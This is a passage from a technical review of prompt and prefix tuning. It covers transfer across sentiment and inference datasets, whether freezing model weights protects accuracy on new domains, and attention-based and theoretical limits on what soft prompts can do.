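The largest losses here are partly due to a change of classes. IMDB, SST-2 and Movie have two classes, while the other three datasets add at least one more, such as "moderate". A prompt trained only on positive and negative reviews was never trained to make "moderate" likely. This probably explains much of the fall in accuracy on restaurant reviews, from 81% to 29%, when the Movie prompt replaces the restaurant prompt.

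Among the three two-class datasets, the average transfer loss is about 9 points. Results range from a loss of 20 points, for Movie to SST-2, to a gain of 3, for IMDB to Movie. That gain is the only case among the 30 sentiment pairs in which a prompt from another dataset beat the target's own prompt. Su and colleagues note that this is more likely when the source has more training data than the target, as IMDB has compared with Movie.

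IMDB, SST-2 and Movie all consist of film reviews, so a shared subject does not prevent a large loss. A prompt trained on film reviews does not always do better on other film reviews than a prompt trained on a different subject. On IMDB, the prompt from laptop reviews scored 80% and the SST-2 prompt 74%. On SST-2, the prompts from laptop reviews, restaurant reviews and tweets scored 86% or 87%, about the same as the IMDB prompt and at least 12 points above the Movie prompt.

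The form of the text may affect transfer as much as its subject does. IMDB and Movie contain whole reviews, while SST-2 contains single sentences. Prompts transferred between IMDB and Movie lose 4 points of accuracy in one direction and none in the other, but prompts transferred between either of them and SST-2 lose 8 to 20 points. The datasets also differ in size, so these six results can't isolate the effect of text length.

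In Li and colleagues' sentiment tests, prompts lost the least accuracy when a film-review source remained, but that source came from the same collection of sentences as the target. Su and colleagues found no consistent advantage from sources that merely shared the target's subject. The smaller loss in Li and colleagues' tests may therefore reflect the shared collection rather than the shared subject.

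The inference results follow a similar pattern.

| Source | MNLI (3 classes) | SNLI (3 classes) | QNLI (2 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | **81** | 77 | 76 |
| SNLI | 74 | **88** | 70 |
| QNLI | 48 | 56 | **90** |

Prompts transferred between MNLI and SNLI, which have the same three classes, lose 7 points of accuracy in one direction and 11 in the other. Prompts trained on QNLI lose more than 30 points on either dataset. QNLI's label words are "yes" and "no", and the other two datasets add "neutral". If the model never predicts "neutral" with a given prompt and a third of the test pairs are neutral, its accuracy can't exceed about 67%.

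These losses are larger in points than those of Li and colleagues, because well-trained prompts have more accuracy to lose. From MNLI to QNLI, accuracy falls by 14 points to 76%, a loss of 35% of the margin over guessing. Li and colleagues' prefix tuning lost 8.4 points on QNLI, but that was 82% of its margin and left it with 52% accuracy.

Prompts did poorly when the task changed. Sentiment prompts scored 33% to 39% on MNLI, where an untrained random prompt scored 33%. Inference prompts scored 50% to 58% on the three two-class sentiment datasets, where the random prompt scored 50% or 51%. A prompt trained on a different dataset for the same task therefore keeps much of what it learned, even when its accuracy falls a lot.

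*On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the later version of the work, extends the comparison to 17 tasks by adding question answering and summarisation, and also covers RoBERTa-large and T5-XXL. The main result is still that prompts transfer well to similar tasks and generally poorly to tasks of a different type.

### Decoder models

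Li and colleagues tested prompt tuning on GPT-2 small, an early and very small decoder model. Decoder models predict each token from those before it, and most current chat models use this design. Accuracy on unseen data was 67.6% for SST-2, 58.5% for MR and 56.3% for CR, the product review dataset, which was again the hardest of the three. On the three inference datasets, accuracy was between 42.6% and 49.7%, again no better than chance.

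The paper also tests prefix tuning on three models with 7 billion weights, using multiple-choice questions about stories and everyday reasoning. When the prompts were trained on two datasets and tested on a third, average accuracy was 67.3% for Llama 2, 73.2% for Alpaca and 79.3% for Vicuna. The paper doesn't give the accuracy of a prompt trained on the target dataset for either GPT-2 or these models, so we can't tell how much accuracy was lost by changing datasets.

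Newer models give prompts a much higher starting point. Belanec, Ostermann and colleagues (2024), in *Task Prompt Vectors*, trained and tested prompts on the same datasets and report these macro-F1 scores:

| Model | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 93.8 | 85.4 | 93.3 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B-chat | 95.6 | 86.1 | 90.3 | 84.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 95.9 | 89.7 | 92.0 | 89.7 |

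Prompt tuning can therefore learn inference well, and accuracy on these two decoder models is high enough for a study to detect a loss. T5-base does well on MNLI and QNLI but scores about 50 on RTE, so near-chance accuracy on one inference dataset doesn't imply the same on others. These scores don't measure transfer, but they affect how serious a given loss would be. If the Llama prompt lost 8 points on SST-2, as prompt tuning did with RoBERTa-large, its error rate would roughly triple, from about 4% to 12%.

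*Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) suggests that any single figure for the loss may be uncertain, although it tests a different kind of classifier. In its method, a language model writes classifiers that work on the output of a frozen encoder. Two versions of the method, each given 8,192 labelled examples from SST-2, produced classifiers that were equally accurate on development data. On IMDB and Yelp reviews, one version scored 82.1% and the other 92.5%. The better version selected among candidate classifiers differently, using repeated splits of the training data. If prompts vary in the same way, two researchers could train on the same source, reach the same accuracy there, and report losses about 10 points apart.

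## Does freezing the model protect accuracy on new domains?

Freezing a model does not reliably protect its accuracy on new domains. Prompts lost up to 20 points when transferred between film-review datasets, even though every pretrained weight stayed fixed. In some experiments, prompts lost less than full fine-tuning did, by as much as 12.5 F1 points on one question-answering dataset, but broader comparisons show little or no advantage.

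### Why freezing might help

Lester and colleagues give two reasons to expect that freezing the model helps on new domains. Full fine-tuning can change anything the model learned in pretraining, whereas training only a prompt keeps the model's general knowledge of language intact and affects the input's representation only indirectly. A prompt also has few trained parameters, which should make it harder to memorise particular words or accidental patterns that predict the label only in the source data.

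The two reasons don't always apply together. Adapters, which are small trained layers inserted between frozen ones, leave every pretrained weight unchanged but can have far more trained parameters than a prompt. LoRA also has few trained parameters, but the model then computes with altered weights.

A prompt with few trained numbers can still overfit. Even if it is too small to memorise thousands of reviews, it can store a rule that one word signals a positive label. In Li and Liang's experiments with prefix tuning, lengthening the prefix beyond about 10 positions for describing tables, or 200 for summarising news, reduced the training loss but gave slightly worse test results, a sign of overfitting.

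### Tests on question answering and paraphrases

To test their argument, Lester and colleagues trained T5 on SQuAD with prompt tuning and with full fine-tuning. They chose checkpoints by F1 score on SQuAD validation data, then tested them on six other question-answering datasets. F1 gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the correct one. They averaged the scores over three runs.

| Test dataset | Text | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning | Difference |
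|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (source) | Wikipedia | 94.9 | 94.8 | −0.1 |
| TextbookQA | Textbooks | 54.3 | 66.8 | +12.5 |
| BioASQ | Medical articles | 77.9 | 79.1 | +1.2 |
| RACE | English exams | 59.8 | 60.7 | +0.9 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 | 88.8 | +0.4 |
| DuoRC | Film plots | 68.9 | 67.7 | −1.2 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 | 67.1 | −1.8 |

The gain on TextbookQA is too large to be run-to-run noise, since its standard error is about 2.7 points. Full fine-tuning leads on DuoRC and DROP by less than two standard errors each, so those differences could be chance. Prompt tuning scores 2.0 points higher on average across the six datasets, but 0.1 points lower when TextbookQA is excluded.

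Lester and colleagues point out that prompt tuning gained more on text less like Wikipedia, such as textbooks and medical articles. Most of the evidence again comes from TextbookQA, because the gain on medical articles was only 1.2 points.

They also tested transfer between the Quora question pairs (QQP) and the news sentence pairs (MRPC). When trained on QQP and tested on MRPC, prompt tuning reached 76.3% accuracy, compared with 73.1% for full fine-tuning. In the other direction the two methods nearly tied, with prompt tuning 0.5 points higher in accuracy and 1.2 points lower in F1.

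Neither method did very well on MRPC. In its validation data, 68.4% of pairs are equivalent, so answering "equivalent" every time would give an F1 of 81.2. Full fine-tuning also had an F1 of 81.2, and prompt tuning had 84.3. Prompt tuning therefore beat a model that had learned little that carried over to the news pairs.

### New topics in generated text

Li and Liang found a larger advantage for frozen models in text generation. They trained GPT-2 to turn tables of facts into sentences using WebNLG, a dataset whose training data covers nine topics and whose test data includes five more. The table gives their BLEU scores.

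| Model | Method | Trained numbers, relative to model size | Familiar topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | Full fine-tuning | 100% | 64.2 | 27.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | Adapters | 3% | 60.4 | 48.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | Adapters | 0.1% | 54.5 | 45.1 |
| GPT-2 medium | Prefix tuning | 0.1% | 62.9 | 45.6 |
| GPT-2 large | Full fine-tuning | 100% | 65.3 | 43.1 |
| GPT-2 large | Prefix tuning | 0.1% | 63.4 | 47.7 |

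On GPT-2 medium, all three methods that preserve the pretrained weights did much better on new topics than full fine-tuning. The larger adapters had about 30 times as many trained parameters as the smaller ones and did better on both familiar and new topics. These results support the idea that preserving the weights helps, but not that training fewer parameters is better.

Freezing only part of the model did not help. When Li and Liang trained just the top two layers of GPT-2 medium, the model scored 18.9 on new topics, below full fine-tuning. It also scored only 53.6 on familiar topics, so part of the problem was that it learned the task less well.

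Prefix tuning beat full fine-tuning on new topics by 17.9 points with GPT-2 medium but by only 4.6 with GPT-2 large. Prefix tuning scored 2.1 points higher with the larger model, while full fine-tuning scored 15.4 points higher. On familiar topics, the full fine-tuning scores differed by only 1.1 points between the two models, so they did not indicate the large difference on new topics.

Li and Liang also tested news summarisation with BART, another pretrained model, using ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written summary. On the standard test data, prefix tuning scored 36.1 and full fine-tuning 37.3. After training on news and testing on sport, prefix tuning scored higher, with 31.5 against 30.3. When training and test articles came from different news sections, such as business and health, prefix tuning led by only 0.3 points. Li and Liang suggest that preserving the pretrained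 weights helps, but call the reason for the gains an open question.

### A wider comparison in question answering

Awadalla and colleagues tested whether freezing protects accuracy, using many more models and datasets. They evaluated more than 350 question-answering models, some of which used prefix tuning, LoRA or one of two kinds of adapter. Averaged over the 15 target datasets, the models using these methods had about the same effective robustness as fully fine-tuned models.

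This does not directly refute Lester and colleagues, because Awadalla and colleagues tested prefix tuning but not prompt tuning. The models may also differ in size, since Lester and colleagues do not say which size of T5 they used for these tests.

Using effective robustness as the measure does not by itself explain the disagreement. In Lester and colleagues' experiment, both methods had almost the same SQuAD score, so the trend predicts almost the same score for both on each target. The F1 differences in their table are therefore approximately equal to the differences in effective robustness.

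Averaging over more datasets matters more. The 15 targets include all six that Lester and colleagues used. The differences they reported on those six add up to 12 points in favor of prompt tuning, so if it made no difference on the other nine, its average advantage across all 15 would be only 0.8 points. An effect of that size would be hard to see in a plot of hundreds of models. Awadalla and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against a large, general benefit from freezing, but prompt tuning could still have a large advantage on a few datasets.

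When trained on few examples, models that wrote the answer as text were more robust than models with a new output layer for marking the answer in the passage, even though training changed all the weights in both cases. Because a new output layer starts with random weights, full fine-tuning can damage useful features elsewhere in the model.

### How fine-tuning can distort features

A feature is a quantity that the model's earlier layers compute from the input and its output layer uses to make a prediction. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compare full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the output layer. Their theory covers a network with two linear layers. In the simplest case, the network has two inputs and one feature:

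$$f(x) = v\,(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$$

Here *b*₁ and *b*₂ are pretrained weights, and *v* is the new output weight. Suppose the correct output is 20*x*₁ + 20*x*₂ and the pretrained feature is 3*x*₁ + 3*x*₂, which is correct except for its scale. Suppose also that *x*₂ is zero in every training example but not in the target domain.

1. Linear probing changes only *v*, which reaches 20/3. The network then gives the correct output for every input, including those it never saw in training.
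2. Full fine-tuning starts with *v* = 0 and changes *v* and *b*₁ together. It never changes *b*₂, because *x*₂ = 0 makes the gradient for *b*₂ zero.
3. With very small training steps, *v*² − *b*₁² keeps its starting value of −9. The network fits the training data when *v* = 4 and *b*₁ = 5.
4. The network now computes 20*x*₁ + 12*x*₂. It is perfect on the source domain, but its response to *x*₂ is 40% too small.

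Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. They prove that as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, linear probing's target error becomes negligible compared with full fine-tuning's. The proof's assumptions include good pretrained features, target inputs that vary in directions absent from the training data, and an output layer that starts out random or zero.

Their experiments used image classifiers. Source accuracy is an average over six datasets and target accuracy an average over ten.

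| Method | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Linear probing was more accurate than full fine-tuning on eight of the ten targets. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which closely resemble their source datasets. On a set of animal photographs, full fine-tuning changed the features of source images more than those of target images, as the theory predicts, but the difference was only about 13%.

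The best results came from linear probing followed by full fine-tuning, which limits distortion without freezing the model. Fine-tuning still changes all the weights, but the features need to change much less because the output layer is already well trained.

The theory applies less directly to continuous prompts. Linear probing leaves the pretrained features unchanged, but a prompt can change the features of any text that attends to it, even though the weights stay fixed. Full fine-tuning also didn't start with a random output layer in Lester and colleagues' tests, because T5 generates answers with its pretrained output layer. A random output layer therefore cannot explain the 12.5-point difference on TextbookQA, though full fine-tuning may have damaged the model's features in some other way.

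### Newer comparisons with LoRA

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on two models with about 400 million weights each. They trained the models on one dataset to judge whether a user's request to a chatbot was safe, then tested them on other datasets, including WildJailbreak (synthetic requests, many of them disguised) and ToxicChat (real user requests). The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe requests.

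| Model and output | Method | Source | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, label | LoRA | 82.6 | 63.8 | 79.1 |
| Encoder, label | Full fine-tuning | 84.6 | 69.6 | 82.4 |
| Decoder, label | LoRA | 78.7 | 55.7 | 76.8 |
| Decoder, label | Full fine-tuning | 81.3 | 57.7 | 77.8 |
| Decoder, label and reason | LoRA | 82.7 | 69.0 | 84.5 |
| Decoder, label and reason | Full fine-tuning | 82.6 | 68.7 | 86.3 |

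LoRA trained about one-fiftieth as many parameters as full fine-tuning, but did worse in five of the six comparisons on new data and was only 0.3 points better in the other. Training the decoder to write a reason after its label made a much larger difference, raising accuracy on WildJailbreak by 11 to 13 points.

The table shows that training only a small number of parameters is not enough to make a model robust. It leaves open whether full fine-tuning is inherently more robust, because these runs used standard learning rates, which put LoRA at a disadvantage. When Alderete and colleagues tuned the rates for both methods on the encoder, the difference on source data nearly disappeared, with LoRA at 84.4% and full fine-tuning at 84.1%. Better learning rates might also shrink LoRA's deficit on new data.

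Other recent work also gives little reason to prefer training fewer parameters. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of adapting an image model, including LoRA, linear probing and full fine-tuning, and found that robustness to new image domains closely followed ordinary accuracy. In *Strategic Over-Parameterization for Generalizable Low-Rank Adaptation*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that training too few parameters often harms generalisation. Their version of LoRA, which uses extra parameters during training, beat ordinary LoRA on language understanding, dialogue, arithmetic and code, but these benchmarks do not isolate a change of domain.

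*ShadowPEFT* (2026) tests transfer with Qwen3 4B, a newer language model, but its training and test datasets are for different tasks. LoRA, a variant called DoRA, and a method that trains a separate small network had average scores on the new tasks within about two points of each other. All three methods keep the pretrained weights frozen, so the experiment cannot show whether freezing helps.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

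Robustness can also mean that a model can detect when an input is unlike its training data. In *Probing Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Language Models with Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, Cho, Park and colleagues (2023) tested this with requests to a bank. They trained models on some types of request and checked whether the models' confidence scores could separate those types from types not used in training. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random familiar request gets a higher score than a random unfamiliar one.

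| Method | GPT-Neo | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 92.5 | 93.7 |
| LoRA | 94.3–94.8 | 94.7–95.8 |
| Prefix tuning | 80.8–89.7 | 94.0–94.9 |

The ranges cover three settings for the number of trained parameters. With GPT-J, both LoRA and prefix tuning beat full fine-tuning, but with GPT-Neo, prefix tuning did much worse. Cho and colleagues report that prefix tuning results fluctuated severely during training, so the low scores may reflect unstable training.

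These results are weak evidence about accuracy on a new domain. The unfamiliar requests belonged to types outside the model's set of labels, so it could not classify them correctly. A review from a new domain still has a correct label among the model's options. A model might recognise a camera review as unfamiliar and still get its sentiment wrong.

### What freezing preserves, and the role of model size

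Freezing guarantees that the original model remains available, but it does not guarantee the model's accuracy while a prompt is in use. As *From Weights to Activations* points out, soft prompts are easy to remove, and without the prompt the model gives the same outputs as before. After full fine-tuning, recovering the original behaviour requires a saved copy of the old weights.

Freezing the model lowers accuracy on the source task less when the model is larger, but there is little evidence that it also protects accuracy on new domains better. With the smaller T5 models, prompt tuning did worse than full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, so a prompt could lose less accuracy on a new domain and still be less accurate there than a fully fine-tuned model.

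Lester and colleagues probably tested domain shift with only one size of T5, since they report 18 runs for these experiments, just enough for three training datasets, two methods and three repeats. Their finding that prompts improve with scale therefore concerns accuracy on the training task and does not show that the advantage on new domains also grows with model size.

In Li and Liang's table-to-text tests, freezing had a smaller advantage in the larger model because full fine-tuning improved so much. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Awadalla and colleagues found only a weak relationship between size and effective robustness in fully fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models.

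## What can a prompt change inside a frozen model?

A prompt changes what the layers compute without changing any weights. In each attention head, it mixes trained values into the output and reduces the text's contribution by an amount that depends on the text. Within the same layer, it cannot change how a text position divides the attention it doesn't give to the prompt among the words.

### The effect on one attention head

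Take one position in the text, such as the gap that the model fills with a label word. Its query gives each position *j* a score *s*ⱼ, and the attention to *j* is proportional to the exponential of that score. Without a prefix, the head's output is an average of the values *v*ⱼ of the words:

$$o(x) = \frac{1}{E_X}\sum_{j \in \text{text}} e^{s_j} v_j, \qquad E_X = \sum_{j \in \text{text}} e^{s_j}$$

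A prefix adds more positions to both sums. Let *E*_P be the sum of the exponentiated scores at the prefix positions, and let v̄_P be the average of the prefix values, weighted by those exponentiated scores. The prefix then contributes *E*_P v̄_P to the numerator, the text contributes *E*_X *o*(*x*) as before, and the denominator becomes *E*_P + *E*_X. The new output is

$$o'(x) = w(x)\,\bar v_P + \big(1 - w(x)\big)\,o(x), \qquad w(x) = \frac{E_P}{E_P + E_X}$$

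*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) derives this formula and uses it to work out what prompts can and cannot do. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) had already described *w* as a gate that controls how much of the original output remains.

The gate never closes completely, because an exponential is always positive. Even a prefix position with an all-zero key has an exponentiated score of 1, so it takes some attention from the text. LoRA, by contrast, can start from exactly the original model, and *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* treats this as a basic difference between the two methods.

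If the prefix has only one position, v̄_P is the same vector for every text. A longer prefix can push the output in different directions, because each query may weight the prefix positions differently. In practice, these weights may vary little. Petrov and colleagues trained a ten-position prefix for GPT-2 on a dataset of emotions and measured how the last input token divided its attention among the ten positions. In the first layer, the division was almost the same for every input, but in the third layer, the attention to three positions varied a lot.

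### The same prompt has different force on different texts

Suppose a prefix has one position with a score of 2, so *E*_P = e² ≈ 7.4. A text of five tokens, each with a score of 0, has *E*_X = 5. The prefix's share is 7.4 / 12.4, or 0.60. With 20 such tokens, the share falls to 7.4 / 27.4, or 0.27.

That difference can reverse the sign of the head's output. If one coordinate of the prefix value is +1 and the text's own output there is −1, the head gives about +0.19 for the short text and −0.46 for the long one. A short text can also reach a sum of 20 if its keys match the query better, for example if each of its five tokens has an exponentiated score of 4. The prefix's score can change too, because the query comes from the text.

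*PrefixMemory-Tuning* also argues that when the input is long relative to the prefix, the prefix has little weight. In its experiments, longer prefixes changed the model's attention more.

One can infer from the formula that a new domain might lower accuracy by changing the prompt's share of attention. Training adjusts the prompt's keys and values to work at the shares typical of source texts. The same prompt may have too little effect on target texts that are longer or contain words that attract more attention, and too much effect on shorter ones. This would fit the losses of 8 to 20 points that Su and colleagues found when they moved prompts between single sentences and whole film reviews. However, they did not measure attention shares, and those datasets differ in other ways. A well-trained prompt might also work over a wide range of shares.

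At the position that predicts the label word, *w* is the prompt's concentration, which Li and colleagues compare with transfer accuracy.

### What stays fixed, and what later layers can change

A prefix that takes a share *w* of a position's attention multiplies the attention to every word by the same factor, 1 − *w*. If a position puts 50% of its attention on "leaks" and 10% on "warranty", a prefix with *w* = 0.60 reduces these to 20% and 4%, so the ratio stays 5 to 1. Full fine-tuning can change the ratio because it changes the weights that produce queries and keys.

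Petrov and colleagues checked this formula on an attention head in the first layer of LLaMA. With a prefix present, the head's attention to the text, rescaled to sum to 1, matched its attention without a prefix. Because the formula is exact, this match confirms that it applies to a real model but adds no separate evidence about accuracy.

The fixed ratios hold only for given inputs to the layer. The first layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and the prefix has changed them. Petrov and colleagues work through a simplified model with one prefix vector and nothing between its two attention layers. Let *μ* be the prefix value in the first layer, *a*ᵢ its share at position *i*, and *o*ᵢ the original output there. If *H* combines the second layer's query and key weights, the score that position *i* gives to position *j* is proportional to

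$$a_i a_j\,\mu^\top H\mu + (1-a_i)\,a_j\,o_i^\top H\mu + a_i(1-a_j)\,\mu^\top H o_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j)\,o_i^\top H o_j$$

When the shares are equal at all positions, the first two terms are the same for every *j*, so they do not affect which words get more attention. The third term raises or lowers the score of word *j* according to that word's content, so a prompt could use it to increase attention to opinion words, for example. The last term is the original score, scaled down. Only this term compares the contents of the two positions, and the prompt cannot change *H*, the rule for comparing them.

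### Causal and bidirectional models

The formula treats the keys and values at prompt positions as given. Whether they depend on the text varies with the method and the model.

| Method | First layer | Later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning, any model | Fixed after training | Fixed after training |
| Prompt tuning, causal model | Fixed after training | Fixed, since the prompt cannot attend to the text after it |
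| Prompt tuning, bidirectional model | Fixed after training | Change with the text |

In a causal model such as GPT-2 or Llama, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. A prompt therefore affects a film review and a camera review differently only because the positions in the two texts have different queries and compete differently with the prompt for attention.

In a bidirectional model such as RoBERTa, the prompt's keys and values contain information about the review from the second layer on, so both *w* and v̄_P can change in more complicated ways. Training can also adjust a prompt position's own query, so the position could learn to attend to opinion words and pass information about them to the gap in a later layer, even though the text positions in the first layer must keep their old ratios.

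*On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning* (2023) studies a simplified layer with one trained prompt vector and finds that it can be more expressive than a single self-attention layer. Petrov and colleagues warn that their own results may not hold for a soft prompt placed after the text, because the prompt's hidden states in deeper layers would depend on the text. The same caution applies to prompt tuning with RoBERTa, the model used for many of the transfer results.

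### Skills that a prompt can and cannot add

Petrov and colleagues propose that a prompt mainly selects among abilities the model acquired in pretraining. For example, a model might continue the text "I didn't enjoy the movie" with a reason, a sentiment label or a French translation, depending on the prompt. They tested the idea on small transformers trained on sequences of numbers.

| Pretraining | New task | Weight training | Prefix tuning |
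|---|---|---|---|
| Sort upwards | Sort downwards | 85% (full fine-tuning) | 0% |
| Sort upwards or downwards, add 1, or add 2 | One of those four tasks | High; no figure given | 90–98% |
| The same four tasks | Sort upwards and add 1 | Not reported | 93% |
| The same four tasks | Count the copies of each number | 92% (LoRA) | 0% |

Before prefix tuning, the model trained on four tasks performed each about a quarter of the time, because nothing in the input indicated which one to do. A tuned prefix made it perform the chosen task. A prefix could also get the model to combine two skills it already had, but could not teach it to count how many times each number appeared in a sequence, which requires comparing each number with the others. LoRA taught the model to count with the same number of trained parameters, so the prefix's small size alone does not explain its failure.

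These are toy models, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the limits apply to large language models. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* reports that prefixes performed badly in language models even though they changed attention patterns considerably, and concludes that an inability to change attention does not explain the poor performance. The two findings are compatible, because a prefix can take a large share of attention and alter later layers while the ratios within one layer stay fixed.

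Limits of this kind cannot explain all the accuracy that prompts lose on new domains. In Su and colleagues' tests, the SST-2 prompt did much worse on IMDB than the prompt trained on IMDB, although both had the same length and used the same frozen model. The IMDB prompt also did fairly well on SST-2, so a prompt that works on both datasets exists, but training on SST-2 did not find it.

### Proofs that prompts can do almost anything

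Several theorems seem to contradict these limits. They differ mainly in what they assume about the frozen model.

Petrov and colleagues prove that a single trained vector can specify any mapping from input tokens to output tokens in a transformer they construct to use the vector as a lookup table. For a vocabulary of *V* tokens, there are *V* to the power *V* such mappings, while an ordinary one-token prompt can select at most *V* of them.

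They also found signs of this extra capacity in LLaMA-7B. Using each of its 32,000 tokens in turn as a prompt gave 24,426 different completions. They found 46,812 different ten-token completions by varying one continuous vector instead, and their search was not exhaustive.

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to continuous functions. It divides the possible inputs and outputs into a fine grid, which leaves a finite number of functions, and constructs a transformer that uses the prompt to select one. The approximation can be as close as desired for any function whose output changes at a limited rate.

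Their paper also proves a limit for models not designed for the purpose. For a given single-layer transformer that meets certain conditions, they construct small datasets that no prompt of any length can memorise. With several layers, under further conditions, no prompt can memorise a dataset in which different inputs share an output. Classification datasets always have shared outputs, but this result does not rule out accurate classification. Memorisation here means matching a target vector exactly, while a classifier only has to make the right label word more probable than the others.

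Later theorems make weaker assumptions about the model. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that prefix tuning a single attention head can approximate any continuous function, and gives bounds on the prefix length required. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves a similar result for one attention layer with random, untrained weights. The prompt makes the layer imitate kernel regression, which predicts by averaging known values and gives more weight to those from similar inputs. Greater accuracy requires a longer prompt, larger prompt vectors or a wider model.

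*In-Context Universal Approximation, Compositional Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation* treats prompts as programs for a fixed transformer and proves that the model can run combinations of simpler programs that a prompt specifies.

These proofs show that a suitable prompt exists, but not that gradient descent would find it from 64 labelled reviews or that it would fit in five vectors. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) makes this objection to the work on prefixes, noting that the proof includes no optimisation or experiments. When a model's weights are random, all the information about the task has to be in the prompt, whereas a prompt for a pretrained model can be short because the model already contains most of what it needs.

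### Theory that deals with new data

A prompt that fits its training examples perfectly may still fail on other texts. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on this kind of failure for text prompts. The number of training examples needed for a prompt's performance to carry over to new examples grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. The new examples must come from the same distribution as the training examples, so for a prompt trained on film reviews, the bound would cover other film reviews but not camera reviews.

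Yu and colleagues also prove that a text prompt much longer than the task can make a model ignore the question, so that with high probability it gives the same answer to all questions with the same length and last token. Similarly, in the attention formula, the text's own contribution to the head disappears as *w* approaches 1.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) considers a change of distribution directly, though the change is between pretraining and the new task. In one case, the model learns in pretraining to predict flips of coins whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For such a model, observing *h* heads and *t* tails gives each possible bias *p* a probability proportional to

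$$p^h(1-p)^t$$

This curve has at most one peak. If the new task uses only two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and another that lands heads 80% of the time, the best predictor would start with a curve that has two peaks. No sequence of flips in the prompt can produce that curve.

A soft prompt can go beyond real flips, so it might avoid this limit. In experiments, soft prompts consistently improved predictions on the new task but could not adapt the model optimally to a mixture of two coins. Changing the weights gave more flexibility. The result shows that pretraining can restrict what a prompt achieves, but we can't use it to predict how much accuracy a sentiment prompt loses between films and cameras.

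### Shared neurons and transfer

If prompts work by drawing on abilities already in the model, two prompts that activate the same parts of it should transfer well to each other's tasks. Su and colleagues tested this on the feed-forward networks, which process each position separately after the attention step. In the form they use, such a network computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(xW_1^\top + b_1,\,0)\,W_2 + b_2$$

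Each entry of the vector max(…, 0) is the activation of one neuron, and a neuron counts as active if its entry is positive. To compare two prompts, Su and colleagues did the following:

1. Run the frozen model on each prompt alone, with no review or other input text.
2. Record which neurons are active in the top three layers at the position that produces the answer.
3. Divide the number of neurons active for both prompts by the square root of the product of the two separate counts.

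For example, if one prompt activates 100 neurons, another activates 144, and they share 60, the overlap is 60 / √(100 × 144), or 0.5.

For each target task, they then ranked the other tasks' prompts twice, once by neuron overlap and once by accuracy on the target, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. They also tested four measures based on the prompt vectors. The table compares neuron overlap with the best of these, the average cosine similarity between vectors of the two prompts.

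| Model | Similarity measure | All targets | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | Prompt vectors | 0.447 | 0.382 | 0.771 |
| RoBERTa-large | Active neurons | 0.497 | 0.709 | 0.456 |
| T5-XXL | Prompt vectors | 0.335 | 0.233 | 0.448 |
| T5-XXL | Active neurons | 0.369 | 0.427 | 0.336 |

Neuron overlap predicted transfer better overall, but only by 0.03 to 0.05. It was much better for sentiment and worse for inference, although there were only three inference targets. On RoBERTa-base, it was better for both.

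The correlation was also weaker in larger T5 models, falling from 0.525 in the smallest to 0.369 in T5-XXL. Su and colleagues suspect that large models have many neurons that can do the same job, so two prompts can have similar effects through different neurons. In support of this, the correlation for T5-XXL rose to 0.463 when they trained three prompts per dataset and counted only the neurons that all three activated.

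These correlations are limited evidence about transfer between domains, because the rankings mix sentiment prompts with prompts for inference, paraphrases and other tasks, and prompts rarely transfer between such different tasks. A measure could therefore correlate fairly well with transfer just by separating the types of task. On RoBERTa-large, average overlap was 0.28 between different datasets of the same type and 0.21 between types. The measurement also uses no input text, so it cannot detect a prompt that activates the right neurons on film reviews but not on camera reviews.

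### Neurons that distinguish the labels

Many active neurons are unrelated to the task. In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) used prompt tuning on RoBERTa-base to look for task-related neurons. They used each neuron's average activation at a prompt position over the training set as a threshold. If the neuron's activation for a given sentence was above the threshold, they counted it as a prediction of one label, and otherwise of the other. They call the most accurate neurons skill neurons.

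The best single neuron classified SST-2 sentences with 91.6% accuracy, almost the same as the 91.8% the whole model reached with prompt tuning. This is possible because RoBERTa is bidirectional, so a neuron's activations at prompt positions depend on the sentence being classified. In a causal model, a neuron at a leading prompt position would have the same activation for every sentence.

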